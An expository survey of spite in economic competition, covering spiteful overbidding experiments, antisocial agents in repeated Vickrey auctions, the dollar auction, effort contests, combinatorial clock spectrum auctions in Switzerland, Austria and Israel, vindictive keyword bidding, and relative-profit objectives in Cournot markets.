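Spite is a much more plausible explanation for overbidding in second-price auctions. About three-fifths of the overbidding in Zurich disappeared when the opponent was a computer. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, trailing bidders who knew one rival's value overbid 31.6% of the time, and more than half of this overbidding appeared only after they learned that they were behind. It is encouraging that such different designs gave similar results, but the match is partly a coincidence because the Zurich figure measures the size of overbids and the other measures how often they occur.

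Experimental results differ on how much spiteful overbidding there is when values are private. Bartling and Netzer find a clear effect, whereas in the other two experiments bids were close to value on average. In the private-value auctions at Shinshu University, an α of 0.13 would have produced an average overbid of about 15 yen, but the actual deviation was less than half of that. This may partly be because the true coefficient is small but positive for many people. With private values, a bidder with α = 0.05 overbids by only about 2 points in 100 on average, which a few careless underbids can hide. If she knows that her rival will bid much more, she can push up the price at almost no risk, so the same small α produces a large overbid. This would also explain why spite was common in Kimbrough and Reiss's experiment, where it cost nothing, but rare in Kirchkamp and Mill's, where people had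 to pay for it.

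## Repeated auctions and auctions in which losers pay

In a single auction, a spiteful bidder usually has to guess how high her rival will bid. But if she faces the same rival repeatedly, she can work out his value from earlier prices.

### Learning a rival's value from past prices

In 2001 the computer scientists Felix Brandt and Gerhard Weiß designed "antisocial" software agents that do this, and Sharma and Sandholm trace the game-theoretic study of spiteful bidding to that work. The agents bid for the same item in every round of a repeated Vickrey auction. Each agent has a "derogation rate", which is the weight a from the first section, equal to α/(1 + α).

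In *An Antisocial Strategy for Scheduling Mechanisms*, Garg, Grosu and Chaudhary extend the idea to computing jobs of different sizes, which go to the lowest bidder. If we reverse their version so that identical items go to the highest bidder, A plays as follows against B, who values the item more.

1. A bids her own value, v, and loses. The price was her own bid, so she learns only that B bid more.
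2. She raises her bid by a small step each round until she wins. The price she then pays is B's bid, and she takes this to be his value, w.
3. She drops back to just under v + a(w − v), which is a fraction a of the way from her value to his.
4. She repeats this bid for as long as she loses. If she wins again, she recalculates from the new price.

The table shows a run in which A's value is 5, B always bids his value of 10, a is 1/2 (so α = 1), and the step is 1.5.

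| Round | A's bid | Winner | Price | A's surplus | B's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | B | 6.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 8 | B | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 9.5 | B | 9.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 11 | A | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| 6 onwards | Just under 7.5 | B | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Once A knows that B bids 10, she lowers her bid to 7.5, the price at which she is indifferent between buying the item and letting B buy it. If she were sure that B would keep bidding 10, she should bid just under 10 instead. But B may suddenly lower his bid and leave her with the item. If she has bid more than 7.5, she may then have to buy at a price at which she would rather have let him win, which cannot happen if she bids 7.5 or less.

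A mildly spiteful bidder loses a lot of utility by searching. In round 5, A loses 5 and B misses the surplus of 5 that he would have had against a truthful rival, so the two cancel out in A's utility at α = 1. At α = 0.1, rounds 2 to 5 together would lower her utility by 3.6. Under the rule, she would then bid only 5.45, which is worth about 0.045 per round, so she would need about 80 more rounds to make up the loss.

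### When two such agents meet, and when the inference fails

Suppose B is antisocial too. After winning the first round at a price of 5, he bids 10 − a(10 − 5), which is below his value. If A then outbids him, she buys at a loss, which he enjoys. When a is 1/2 for both and they know each other's values, both bid 7.5, and neither can gain by changing their bid.

In the repeated auction, however, each bidder mistakes the other's bid for the other's true value. With the same step as before, B bids 7.5, 8.25 and 9 in rounds 2 to 4. A outbids him in round 4 and pays 9. She concludes that his value is 9 and lowers her bid to 7, and from then on B wins at a price of 7. If a is 4/5 for both, the price settles at 5.8, compared with 9 if B had bid truthfully, because A infers from B's early bid of 6 that he places little value on the item. The exact prices depend on the size of the step, but an antisocial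 B always bids below his value after the first round, so A always underestimates it.

A bidder can mislead a rival without being spiteful. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who let learning algorithms bid for them. In second-price auctions, a user can gain by giving their own algorithm a false value for the item, so prices need not reveal what the item is worth to anyone.

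Garg and colleagues note another limit, which arises when a third bidder's value lies between the other two. If C values the item at 8 and bids truthfully, B pays 8 whether A bids 5 or 7.5, so A's spite has no effect. The method also requires values to stay the same or, as in the scheduling version, change in proportion to job size. If each round brings a new item with unrelated values, A can learn very little from last week's price.

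### The dollar auction

Unlike in a Vickrey auction, the loser pays in the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. Two players take turns bidding for a dollar. Each must either beat the other's last bid or pass, and once bidding has started, a pass ends the auction. The higher bidder gets the dollar, but both players pay their last bids.

Suppose one player has bid 5 cents and the other 10. The first can give up and lose 5 cents, or bid 15 in the hope of gaining 85. She faces the same kind of choice at every later stage, even once the bids pass a dollar and winning can only reduce her loss. In experiments, the winning bid is often considerably more than a dollar.

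Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that selfish players with equal, limited budgets should not escalate at all. Waniek and colleagues sketch the proof, which works backwards from the end. Suppose the prize is 10, each player has a budget of 25, and bids are whole numbers. Nobody gains by raising a bid by 10 or more to win 10, so the largest worthwhile raise is 9. A player who has bid 16 can therefore afford to go to 25, which nobody can beat. To stop her, a rival with a lower bid would have to go to 25 at once, a raise of more than 9, so he gives up. A bid of 16 is then as good as a bid of 25, and by the same reasoning a bid of 7 is as good as 16. The first player bids 7, the second passes, and the winner keeps 3. For a prize s and budgets b, the opening bid is

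(b − 1) mod (s − 1) + 1,

where "mod" gives the remainder after division.

Spite changes this calculation in two ways. A winning player gains the prize and also takes it from her rival, so she is willing to raise her bid by any amount less than 1 + α times the prize. When both bids rise by 1, she loses 1 but gains α from her rival's loss, so she prefers the auction to end at low bids if α is below 1 and is happy for both of them to keep paying if α is above 1.

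*The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the case in which players know each other's spite coefficients. The table applies its results to a prize of 10 and budgets of 25.

| Spite coefficients | Final bids | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 7 and 0 | The first player to move wins |
| 0 and 1/3 | 0 and 1 | The spiteful player wins, whoever moves first |
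| Both 1/3 | 0 and 0 | Nobody bids |
| 1/2, and 1 or more | 0 and 1 | The more spiteful player wins |
| Both 1 or more | 25 and 15 | The auction escalates |

In the last row, the players outbid each other by 1 until one of them reaches 15, then the other jumps to 25. Together they pay 40 for a prize of 10, and each ends up 15 worse off.

In two of the other rows, a spiteful player gains money because her rival knows she is spiteful. A selfish player knows that a rival with α = 1/3 will raise her bid by as much as 13 to win. He would have to open with 13 to keep her out, which is more than the prize is worth, so he lets her take it for 1. When both players have α = 1/3, the lowest safe opening bid is 12, so the prize goes unclaimed. This outcome depends heavily on the budget. If each player had 27 instead of 25, the first player could win with a bid of 1.

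The player with α = 1/2 in the fourth row stays out because a fight would cost her 15. The fight would leave her rival 24 worse off than if he had won with a bid of 1, but at α = 1/2 that is worth only 12 to her. She would fight if her α were above 0.625, or if both budgets were 18 or less. A larger budget deters a moderately spiteful player because it makes a fight longer and more expensive. When both players have an α of 1 or more, it only increases their losses.

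These results make spite a doubtful explanation for the escalation in experiments. The second-price auctions in the previous section implied an α of about 0.1. If both players have that coefficient and know it, the first bids 5 and the second passes. In theory, selfish players can also escalate. Leininger showed that this can happen when players randomize, and Demange that it can happen when they are unsure of each other's strength. *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* describes equilibria with three rivals in which a player who has fallen behind the other two tries to overtake them.

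### Hidden spite, unequal budgets and inherited fights

Spite has a different effect when the rival doesn't suspect it. In their earlier paper, Waniek and colleagues consider a selfish player who follows O'Neill's strategy because he believes his opponent is selfish too. He opens with 7 and expects her to pass. If her α is between 0.6 and 1, she bids 16 instead, and he gives up. She loses 6 to make him lose 7. If her α is below 0.6, she passes as he expected.

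A malicious player, who cares only about her rival's loss, lets a selfish rival bid first. He bids 7, she bids 8, and he then bids 16, which should win according to his strategy. She bids 25, so he pays 16 and wins nothing. Waniek and colleagues find that any player with an α above 1 does best to copy her strategy when the selfish player moves first. The selfish player errs by never revising his view of her, even after she makes a bid that no selfish player would make. A person would probably become suspicious sooner, so these figures are best treated as an upper limit on what hidden spite can achieve.

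With unequal budgets, a malicious player can do more harm if she has slightly less money than her rival. Suppose the prize is worth 10. If she has more money, a selfish rival who moves first opens with 9, hoping to gain 1. She bids 10, and he gives up because he can't win a longer fight, so he loses only 9. But if she has 24 and he has 25, he keeps raising because he knows he can outbid her in the end and each raise looks worthwhile to him. He finally pays 25 for the prize and loses 15. Waniek and colleagues find that the poorer malicious player does more damage whenever her budget is above 2s − 2, where s is the value of the prize. That threshold is 18 here. They conclude that she should hide her budget as well as her motive.

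Players sometimes enter a fight that others began, as a new government may inherit an arms race. Waniek and colleagues study this in the 2017 paper by starting the auction at bids other than zero. The player in the earlier example, who has α = 1/2 and would not bid against a rival with an α of 1 or more, still passes if she inherits a bid of 6 against his 7, but fights to the end if she inherits 7 against his 8. The money already spent is gone in either case, but at 7 she is closer to the limit of the budgets, so the rest of the fight costs her less.

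If both players have an α of 1 or more, they stop bidding only when the leader has already overspent. At α = 1, the trailing player gives up once the leader is ahead by at least the value of the prize, because the leader has then paid more for his lead than he will gain from it. The higher the trailing player's α, the fewer the positions in which she will give up. If both players have an α below 1, a bidding fight that is already under way ends after at most one more bid.

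Waniek and colleagues suggest the American arms build-up under Reagan as a real case of spiteful bidding, since many people believe it was meant to exhaust the Soviet economy. But a government that expects to be safer once its rival is exhausted has a selfish reason to do this, even if it places no value on the harm itself.

### Contests of effort

Contestants often spend effort instead of money, and the one who spends the most does not always win. The simplest model is the lottery contest, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. Suppose A and B compete for a prize of 12. In the selfish equilibrium, each spends 3, wins half the time, and gains 3 on average.

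If A spends 4 instead, her chance of winning rises to 4/7 and her average gain falls slightly, to 2.86. B's gain falls much further, to 2.14, so A is now ahead of B. If contestants imitate whoever does best, or if the less successful drop out, higher spending will spread.

Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2004) ask where this process stops. They look for an evolutionarily stable level of effort, meaning one at which nobody who deviates earns more than those who do not. With n contestants and a prize V, suppose all but one spend y and the last spends x. The difference between her payoff and that of each of the others is

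(x − y) × [V/(x + (n − 1)y) − 1].

Suppose n contestants compete for a prize worth V, and each wins with probability equal to her share of total effort. If one contestant spends x and the others spend y each, her expected payoff exceeds each of theirs by (x − y)[V/(x + (n − 1)y) − 1]. When y = V/n, this difference is never positive. If she spends more than y, total effort exceeds V and the bracket is negative. If she spends less, the bracket is positive but x − y is negative. The stable effort is therefore V/n each, and the contestants together spend the whole value of the prize. In the selfish equilibrium, each spends only (n − 1)V/n².

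With two contestants and a prize of 12, the evolutionarily stable effort is 6 each, twice the selfish level, and contestants gain nothing on average. The difference shrinks in larger contests. With ten contestants, total effort is 10.8 at the selfish level and 12 at the evolutionarily stable level.

The same effort results if each contestant maximizes her own payoff minus the average payoff of her rivals. With two contestants, this objective corresponds to α = 1. For other values of α, each contestant spends (1 + α)V/4, so at α = 0.1 total effort rises from 6 to 6.6. At the 0.66 that Kirchkamp and Mill estimated from their all-pay auctions, total effort would be about 10. In an auction the seller receives what spiteful bidders overpay, but the extra effort in a lottery contest is wasted unless it is useful in itself.

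The evolutionary result requires contestants to compare themselves with their opponents. If A's success depends on how she does relative to a very large population, and she meets only one member at a time, harming her opponent B hardly changes her standing, and stable effort falls to the selfish level. Firms in a small industry usually compare themselves with direct competitors, and a similar argument applies to how much they produce.

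## Spectrum and keyword auctions: real markets where spite is suspected

Governments sell mobile operators the right to use radio frequencies, and these sales have led to public accusations of spiteful bidding. Operators have the commercial motive described earlier, since a rival that overspends becomes a weaker competitor. Janssen and Kasberger (2019), in *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction*, point to a second motive. Because nobody knows exactly what a licence is worth, a company may judge its bidding team by comparing what it paid with what its rivals paid.

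The three best-known accusations of spiteful bidding come from Switzerland, Austria and Israel. The Swiss and Austrian sales used the combinatorial clock auction, and most research on spite in spectrum sales concerns this format.

### How the combinatorial clock auction works

An operator often needs several licences together, so this auction lets it bid for whole packages. It has three main steps.

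1. In the clock rounds, the auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence, and each bidder names the package she would buy at those prices. If bidders ask for more licences of some type than there are, the auctioneer raises its price and holds another round. The rounds end when demand no longer exceeds supply, but nobody has won anything yet.
2. In the supplementary round, each bidder makes sealed bids for as many packages as she likes. Her clock bids still count, and they also limit her new ones. Roughly, if she bids for more licences than she last asked for, she can add only what the extra ones cost when she gave them up.
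3. The auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, taking at most one from each bidder. Each winner pays the amount by which her presence reduces what the others' bids could have added up to.

With a single licence, the last step is a second-price auction. A winner's own bids do not affect what she pays for a given package, so the designers expected bidders to be truthful.

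Suppose there are two identical licences and no minimum price. A and B each value one licence at 10 and two at 14. In the clock rounds, each asks for two licences until the price reaches 4, and then for one. Demand now equals supply, so the clock stops. In the supplementary round, neither can bid over 4 more for two licences than for one.

A is now sure to win exactly one licence. If she bids 10 for it, B cannot outbid her, because he can add only 4 for a second one. She cannot win both either, because B has already bid 4 for one licence and she can add no more than 4 for a second. Her bid for both licences therefore doesn't affect what she wins or pays, but it determines what B pays, which is her bid for both minus her bid for one. B pays 4 if she bids her true value of 14 for both, and nothing if she doesn't bid for both.

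A can make B pay still more by asking for both licences until the price reaches 8. The clock keeps running because she and B together ask for three licences and only two are for sale. When she drops to one, she can bid 8 extra for the second.

| What A does | A's highest bid for both | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no new bid for both | 6, from the clock | 4 | 0 |
| Bids her true values | 14 | 4 | 4 |
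| Asks for both until the price is 8, then bids the maximum | 18 | 4 | 8 |

A has a surplus of 6 in every row. The first two rows involve no risk, but the third does, because A doesn't know B's value while the clock is running. If one licence had been worth only 6 to B, he might have dropped out at that price and left A paying more for a second licence than the 4 it is worth to her.

### What spite does to bids and efficiency

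A selfish bidder is indifferent between the rows of the table, so even the mildest spite decides which one she picks. Studies of this auction mostly assume this mild, lexicographic form of spite, in which a bidder never gives up any of her own surplus to hurt a rival. Janssen and Karamychev (2016) show in *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions* that truthful bidding is then no longer an equilibrium. The clock's limits on later bids are meant to keep bidders honest, but a bidder can also use them to work out which of her bids cannot win.

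An earlier version of the article, *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (2013), analyzes the supplementary round. Each bidder can calculate a "knock-out bid" for her final clock package, the amount above which her rivals cannot stop her from winning it. Suppose everyone bid truthfully in the clock phase, demand exactly equals supply at the end, each final package is worth more than its knock-out bid, and nobody bids for packages smaller than their final one. Then each bidder secures her final package, bids the maximum on larger ones, and pays her full knock-out bid.

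In a numerical example, three operators compete for six licences, three in each of two bands. A pair of licences, one from each band, is worth 40 to an operator, and a third licence adds 6.5 or 10, depending on the band. If all three operators bid their values, each wins one licence per band and pays 16.5. If they bid truthfully in the clock phase and then bid the maximum, each pays 23. Bids for all three licences in a single band set this higher price, although that package is worth nothing to any operator.

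The condition about smaller packages matters because a high bid for a large package can win if it is compatible with another bidder's bid for a small one. Janssen and Karamychev think the condition was realistic where operators were buying back most of the spectrum they already used and could not survive on less.

They also find that a bidder may gain by keeping her demand high for an extra clock round, as A did in the third row. Levin and Skrzypacz (2016) reached a different conclusion using a model in which two bidders divide a single good. Janssen and Kasberger report that this model has many equilibria when bidders are selfish, because indifferent bidders can choose differently. When bidders are spiteful, they ask for too little in the clock rounds and the final division is inefficient. But the model restricts how bidders can behave in those rounds, and one version lets them make later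 bids that the auction's rules would forbid.

Janssen and Kasberger keep to the rules and find that if a strong bidder is truthful in the clock phase, the price at which the clock stops reveals her strength. Her rival then knows how far he can push up her bill without winning spectrum he doesn't want. Janssen and Kasberger prove that no equilibrium both reveals the bidders' strength and allocates the spectrum efficiently. When the bidders are known to be fairly similar, they can still reach an efficient outcome, but only by bidding for far more spectrum than they want until the clock phase is nearly over. They therefore learn little from the early rounds, although the clock is meant to provide information.

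When bidders are very uncertain about their rival's strength, no symmetric equilibrium is efficient. Some strong bidders cut their demand early to appear weaker, and the caps then prevent them from bidding their full value for larger amounts. In one example, two almost equally strong bidders should each get half of the spectrum, but the slightly stronger one gets all of it, which wastes 20% of the attainable value. A sealed auction with the same payment rule and no clock always has an efficient equilibrium, even with spiteful bidders.

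### Switzerland, Austria and Israel

Three operators paid nearly CHF 1 billion for spectrum in Switzerland in February 2012, and three paid about €2 billion in Austria in October 2013. The table shows what each operator got, based on ComCom and OFCOM's *Results of the auction of all mobile radio frequencies in Switzerland* (2012) and *Multiband Auction 2013* (2014) by RTR, the Austrian regulator. The last column ignores differences between frequency bands, some of which are worth much more than others.

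| Operator | Spectrum | Price | Price per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (Switzerland) | 160 MHz | CHF 154.7m | CHF 1.0m |
| Sunrise (Switzerland) | 160 MHz | CHF 481.7m | CHF 3.0m |
| Swisscom (Switzerland) | 255 MHz | CHF 359.8m | CHF 1.4m |
| A1 Telekom (Austria) | 140 MHz | €1,029.9m | €7.4m |
| T-Mobile (Austria) | 90 MHz | €654.5m | €7.3m |
| Hutchison (Austria) | 50 MHz | €330.1m | €6.6m |

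Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom, although Swisscom got at least as much spectrum in every band but one. Sunrise also paid three times as much as Orange for the same total amount of spectrum, though Sunrise got 20 MHz more in the valuable 900 MHz band. Swissinfo reported that all three operators, including Sunrise, said they were satisfied.

Austria's 2013 multiband auction raised a surprising total. RTR's *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013) describes 72 clock rounds followed by more than 4,000 supplementary bids from three bidders. Over 65% of these bids were for the largest packages allowed, each about half of the spectrum on sale. The bidders bid almost the maximum the caps allowed on these packages, but sometimes only 60% to 70% of it on smaller ones. RTR calculated that without the bids for very large packages, revenue would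 have been about €1 billion.

Georg Serentschy, who headed RTR's telecommunications division, said the bidders could have paid about half as much if they had been less aggressive. They could have done so as a group, but a single bidder who bid less in the supplementary round would mainly have reduced her rivals' payments, not her own.

Two of the three operators went to court, arguing that a bidder could have ended up with no spectrum at all, so everyone had to bid too much to be safe. RTR replied that by round 58 each of them could guarantee itself a package by raising its final clock bid. The Administrative Court upheld the result in December 2014. The operators' complaint was not about spite as such, but in its reply to the critics RTR conceded that the operators may have bid on very large packages to raise competitors' costs and so do relatively better themselves.

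Aradhye and colleagues recount that in Israel's 5G auction of August 2020, Cellcom had to pay 30% more than Pelephone for a worse package, and 80% more than the third bidder, Partner. Cellcom's chief executive tweeted that evening, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". The company argued in the Administrative Court that the auction's design had allowed manipulation and spiteful bidding, but it lost the case.

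### Gaps without spite

A selfish bidder can also leave a rival with a much larger bill than its own. In the two-licence example, if B values both licences at 19 instead of 14 and nothing else changes, truthful bidding still gives each bidder one licence. A's bids make B pay 14 − 10 = 4, and B's bids make A pay 19 − 10 = 9. A pays more than twice as much for an identical licence because B has more use for a second one, not because B tried to hurt her. This gap is larger than the one between Sunrise and Swisscom and either of Cellcom's, but smaller than the one between Sunrise and Orange. We can therefore infer very little about motives from unequal bills alone.

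Limited budgets have a similar effect. If A cannot bid more than 10 in total, she can bid no more for both licences than for one, and B pays nothing. Janssen and Karamychev point out that a bidder with a tight budget may therefore pay far more than its rivals for similar spectrum. The National Audit Office's *4G radio spectrum auction lessons learned* (2015), a review of Britain's 2013 sale, found that at least two bidders appeared to have limited budgets.

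Spite does not always produce a gap either. If all bidders push up each other's prices as far as they can, they may all end up paying about the same, as in Austria. A large gap is more likely when one bidder holds back and the others do not. Cellcom's chief executive, who had a bad result to explain, said this had happened.

The Austrian bids for very large packages look suspicious, but A1 Telekom won a package of the maximum size, so some of these bids were for spectrum that a bidder wanted. RTR estimates that all such bids together added €1 billion to the price, whatever their motive. It notes that an operator with a large block can run two generations of mobile technology side by side, which makes extra spectrum more valuable. A bidder might also have hoped to leave a competitor with nothing and share the market with one rival instead of two, though RTR considers this implausible given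 how the clock rounds went. That motive is closer to the fixed losses in the patent example than to spite about price.

Bidding up to the cap doesn't prove much either. A's truthful bid of 14 in the second row of the table was exactly at her cap, because the rules are designed to let a bidder who was honest in the clock rounds bid her full value later. The clock rounds are more informative, since a spiteful bidder keeps asking for licences after their price exceeds their value to her. Janssen and Kasberger note that the Austrian bidders asked for close to the maximum during much of the clock phase, as their model predicts, but they don't rule out other explanations. An investigator would need the valuations each company had approved before the auction to rule those out. A bid for a package the bidder could not use, like the three licences in a single band, would be stronger evidence than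 a high bid for a useful package.

Changing what bidders know could also help, as it did in the laboratory. If some spectrum may be left over when the clock stops, and bidders aren't told how much, a very large bid could win by accident. A spiteful bidder should then be more cautious, while a truthful one has no reason to change her bids. In Austria, spectrum in two bands was left over when the clock stopped, and the British regulator Ofcom saw this as a possible reason why raising rivals' prices would have been risky. Janssen and Kasberger disagree, because in some of their equilibria bidders can safely raise each other's prices even though spectrum is left over.

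Companies certainly know that the opportunity exists. NERA, a consultancy that had advised bidders in more than ten of these auctions, wrote a report for the operator Telefónica UK describing circumstances in which tactical bids can improve a bidder's result, either in absolute terms or relative to its rivals. Telefónica UK had an interest in the question, but the report shows that bidders could plan for relative results.

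*Consultation Award 700 1500 2100 MHz* (2018), from the regulator RTR, advises on a later Austrian sale. It calls for a format that is strategically simple and as robust as possible against strategic bidding, but still includes a combinatorial clock auction among the options.

### One price for several identical items

If every winner pays the same price, no winner can complain that a rival paid less for the same item. But winners may still want to raise each other's price, as in the auctions of identical items that Vetsikas and Jennings study.

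If the price is the highest losing bid, the number of items makes no difference, and everyone bids as in a second-price auction. If the price is the lowest winning bid, the number matters a great deal. Suppose m items are for sale and A's bid is the lowest winning one. If she raises it by 1, she pays 1 more, but so does each of the other m − 1 winners, which is worth α(m − 1) to her. The two effects cancel when

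α = 1/(m − 1).

At this level of spite, everyone bids their value in equilibrium. With less spite they bid below it, and with more they bid above it. The threshold is 1 for two items, 0.25 for five and 0.1 for eleven. The weak spite that second-price experiments suggest could therefore eliminate shading when many items are for sale.

This depends on A adding up the surpluses of all her rivals. If she compares herself with the average rival instead, each rival counts for less as the number of rivals grows, and she never bids above her value.

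Vetsikas and Jennings show that, under either pricing rule, a spiteful bidder does not benefit in equilibrium from buying a second item she doesn't need just to keep it from a rival. She would deprive one rival of an item and make the others pay more, but she would have to pay for the extra item herself. Buying it can be worthwhile if her rivals bid too little by mistake, since they then have a large surplus to lose.

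### Vindictive bidding for keywords

Search engines auction the advertising positions next to their results. In the basic version, each advertiser bids an amount per click. The highest bidder gets the top position, the second-highest gets the next, and so on, and each pays the bid of the advertiser just below. An advertiser can therefore make the rival just above her pay more, at no cost to herself, by raising her bid to just under the rival's. This is called vindictive bidding.

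Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks a day and the second 60, and the minimum price is 1 per click. A click is worth 8 to A and 10 to B. B bids 4.50 and has the top position. A is second, where she pays 1 per click and earns 60 × 7 = 420. If she bids 2, B earns 100 × 8 = 800. If she bids 4.49, her own earnings don't change, but B's fall to 551.

With only these two advertisers, the outcome is stable. B would earn 540 in second place, so he prefers to stay at the top. A would have to pay 4.50 per click to overtake him and would earn only 350.

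Adding a third advertiser, C, and a third position that brings 40 clicks changes the outcome. Suppose all three advertisers are vindictive. The second bids just under the first, and the third just under the second, so all three bids are almost the same. If the bids are below what a click is worth to the advertiser in the middle, she can move to the top, where she gets more clicks at almost the same price. If they are at or above that value, she earns next to nothing and would do better at the bottom, where clicks cost only 1. In either case she moves, the others respond, and another advertiser ends up in the middle.

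No set of fixed bids is stable in this example. According to Aradhye and colleagues, Zhou and Lukose (2007) found that keyword auctions with vindictive bidding may have no equilibrium without randomization. Bids might then keep changing even if advertisers' values stay the same, so constant changes in bids don't necessarily mean that demand is changing.

An advertiser can also use vindictive bids to exhaust a rival's budget. Suppose B will spend at most 300 a day. When A bids 2, B's 100 clicks cost 200 and his advertisement runs all day. When A bids 4.49, B's budget runs out after about 67 clicks, roughly two-thirds of the way through the day if clicks arrive evenly. A then has the top position for the remaining third, still at the minimum price, and gets about 33 clicks in that time instead of 20.

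A selfish advertiser would do the same, because the extra clicks are worth money to her. The search engine could look for spite in its own records. If A's bid rises and falls with B's while A stays in second place, and B never runs out of money, the extra clicks cannot explain A's bids. The search engine would still have to rule out that A was testing how much the top position would cost.

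## Relative profit in markets without an auctioneer

Most firms sell without an auction. They decide how much to produce or what price to charge, and these decisions affect their competitors' profits. Buyers usually gain when these firms are spiteful, whereas spiteful bidding in an auction usually benefits the seller.

### Two firms choosing output

The usual starting point is a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In Cournot competition, firms decide at the same time how much to produce, and the price settles at the level at which buyers take all of it. Suppose firms A and B make the same product at a cost of c per unit, and the price is a minus their total output. If they produce q_A and q_B, A's profit is

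(a − c − q_A − q_B) × q_A.

If A maximizes its own profit minus α times B's, its best output is

q_A = [a − c − (1 − α)q_B]/2.

A selfish firm cuts its output by half a unit for every unit that B adds. A spiteful firm cuts it by less, and at α = 1 it ignores B's output altogether. If both firms have the same α, each produces

q = (a − c)/(3 − α).

The table uses a − c = 12. Buyers' surplus is the most they would have paid for what they bought, minus what they paid. In this model it is half the square of total output.

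| Spite coefficients | Outputs of A and B | Price minus cost | Profits of A and B | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| Both 0.1 | 4.14 and 4.14 | 3.72 | 15.4 and 15.4 | 34.2 |
| A 1, B 0 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 |
| Both 1 | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 72 |

A spiteful firm produces more because each extra unit lowers the price its rival gets on every unit sold. Two firms that care only about the difference between their profits push the price down to cost and make no profit.

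Equal spite leaves total surplus unchanged in a one-item auction, but here it raises it from 64 when both firms are selfish to 72 when both have α = 1. Surplus rises because spiteful firms produce units that selfish firms hold back even though buyers value them at more than they cost to make.

### Why the rival gives way

In the third row, A earns 18, although it would have earned only 16 if it had tried to maximize its profit. A earns more because B produces less. If B had kept producing 4, A's output of 6 would have reduced the margin to 2 and A's profit to 12. But B expects A to produce 6, and against that output B earns 9 by producing 3 and only 8 by producing 4. B therefore produces 3, which raises the margin to 3. A weaker preference also raises A's profit. With α = 0.1 against a selfish rival, A earns 16.5 and B earns 15.0.

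Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, ask how general this is. They study symmetric games in which some players care only about their own payoff, while the others also care about how it compares with the average payoff. They measure this comparison with a ratio, whereas the α formula uses a difference. They say the players who care about the comparison have a strategic advantage if they earn strictly more than the selfish players in every equilibrium in which players of the same type act alike.

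One class of games with this property has strategic substitutes, meaning that when one player does more, the others want to do less. Cournot competition is the standard case. Koçkesen and colleagues prove the advantage under these main conditions:

- When a player raises its action, everyone else's payoff falls. (There is a mirror-image version in which everyone else's payoff rises.)
- Whoever takes the higher action earns more, as the larger firm does when the price is above cost. This condition is unnecessary if only one player cares about relative payoff.
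- If all players were selfish, the game would have no equilibrium in which they acted differently.

The last condition rules out games such as hawk-dove. Suppose two players earn 10 each if both are peaceful and 1 each if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter earns 15 and the player who yields earns 5. For a player with α = 0.1 who expects a selfish rival to fight, yielding is worth 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3.5 and fighting is worth 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, so the player yields and earns a third as much as the rival.

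The advantage also exists in games with strategic complements, where players want to match each other's moves, as when firms with similar products compete on price. If A, the selfish player, earns more than B in such a game, B could copy A's action. Because of the complementarity, an action that was A's best reply to B works even better for B against A, so copying it would raise B's payoff and make it equal to A's. The selfish player therefore cannot be ahead in equilibrium. With more than two players, the proof needs the second condition in the list unless only one of them cares about relative payoff. Hehenkamp finds in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games* that the advantage extends beyond these two classes.

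But a firm can earn more than its rival and still earn less than if it had been selfish. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Two selfish firms charge 4 and earn 32 each. If A has α = 1, it charges 3, and B responds by charging 3.75. A then earns 29.25 and B earns 28.13. B's price cut hurts A, whereas when firms compete on output, B responds to A's higher output by producing less, which helps A.

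### Managers' contracts

Owners who care only about profit may want a manager with a different objective. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) let each owner pay a manager according to a mixture of profit and sales revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts and then choose output. A manager who is paid partly for sales acts as though production cost less than it does, and so produces more.

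If only A's owner does this, the best contract gives the outcome in the third row of the table, with A earning 18 and B earning 9. But B's owner can do the same. When both do, each manager acts as though the unit cost were 2.4 lower than it is, each firm produces 4.8, and each earns 11.52. Both owners would earn more if both managers maximized profit, but either owner would earn less by being the only one to hire such a manager.

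We can do the same calculation for contracts that reward relative profit, where each owner in effect chooses their manager's α. Both owners choose 1/3 and earn 13.5. They stop well short of 1 because a more spiteful rival cuts its output less when the other firm expands. A manager with α = 1 produces 6 whatever the other firm does. Against such a manager, an owner does best with a selfish manager, who earns 9, while a second manager with α = 1 would earn nothing.

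Koçkesen and colleagues show that an owner facing a profit-maximizing Cournot rival will always put some weight on relative profit in a manager's pay, even if demand and costs are not linear. They also mention that owners might use relative pay for a non-strategic reason, because comparing a manager with competitors helps distinguish bad management from an industry-wide recession. A firm that adopts relative pay for this reason may gain a strategic advantage without planning to.

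When firms compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners instead penalize sales, so that managers charge more and competitors follow. Both owners gain, and buyers lose. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise finds that delegation moves output competition towards the competitive outcome and price competition towards the collusive one. Fershtman and Judd also show that the distortion disappears in Cournot markets as the number of firms grows.

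### When rivals cannot see the objective

B reduces its output only because it knows that A will produce 6. If B believes that A is selfish, B produces 4, and A earns 12 instead of 18. This is the main objection to the idea that spite is profitable. A hidden preference doesn't change what B expects, so it doesn't change B's output, and when a rival's output is fixed, a firm can't earn more than it would by maximizing its own profit.

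Suppose half of all firms are spiteful (α = 1) and the rest are selfish, and firms meet at random in pairs without knowing each other's type. A selfish firm then produces 3.6 and earns about 13 on average, while a spiteful one produces 6 and earns 7.2. If the more profitable type spreads, spiteful firms will die out.

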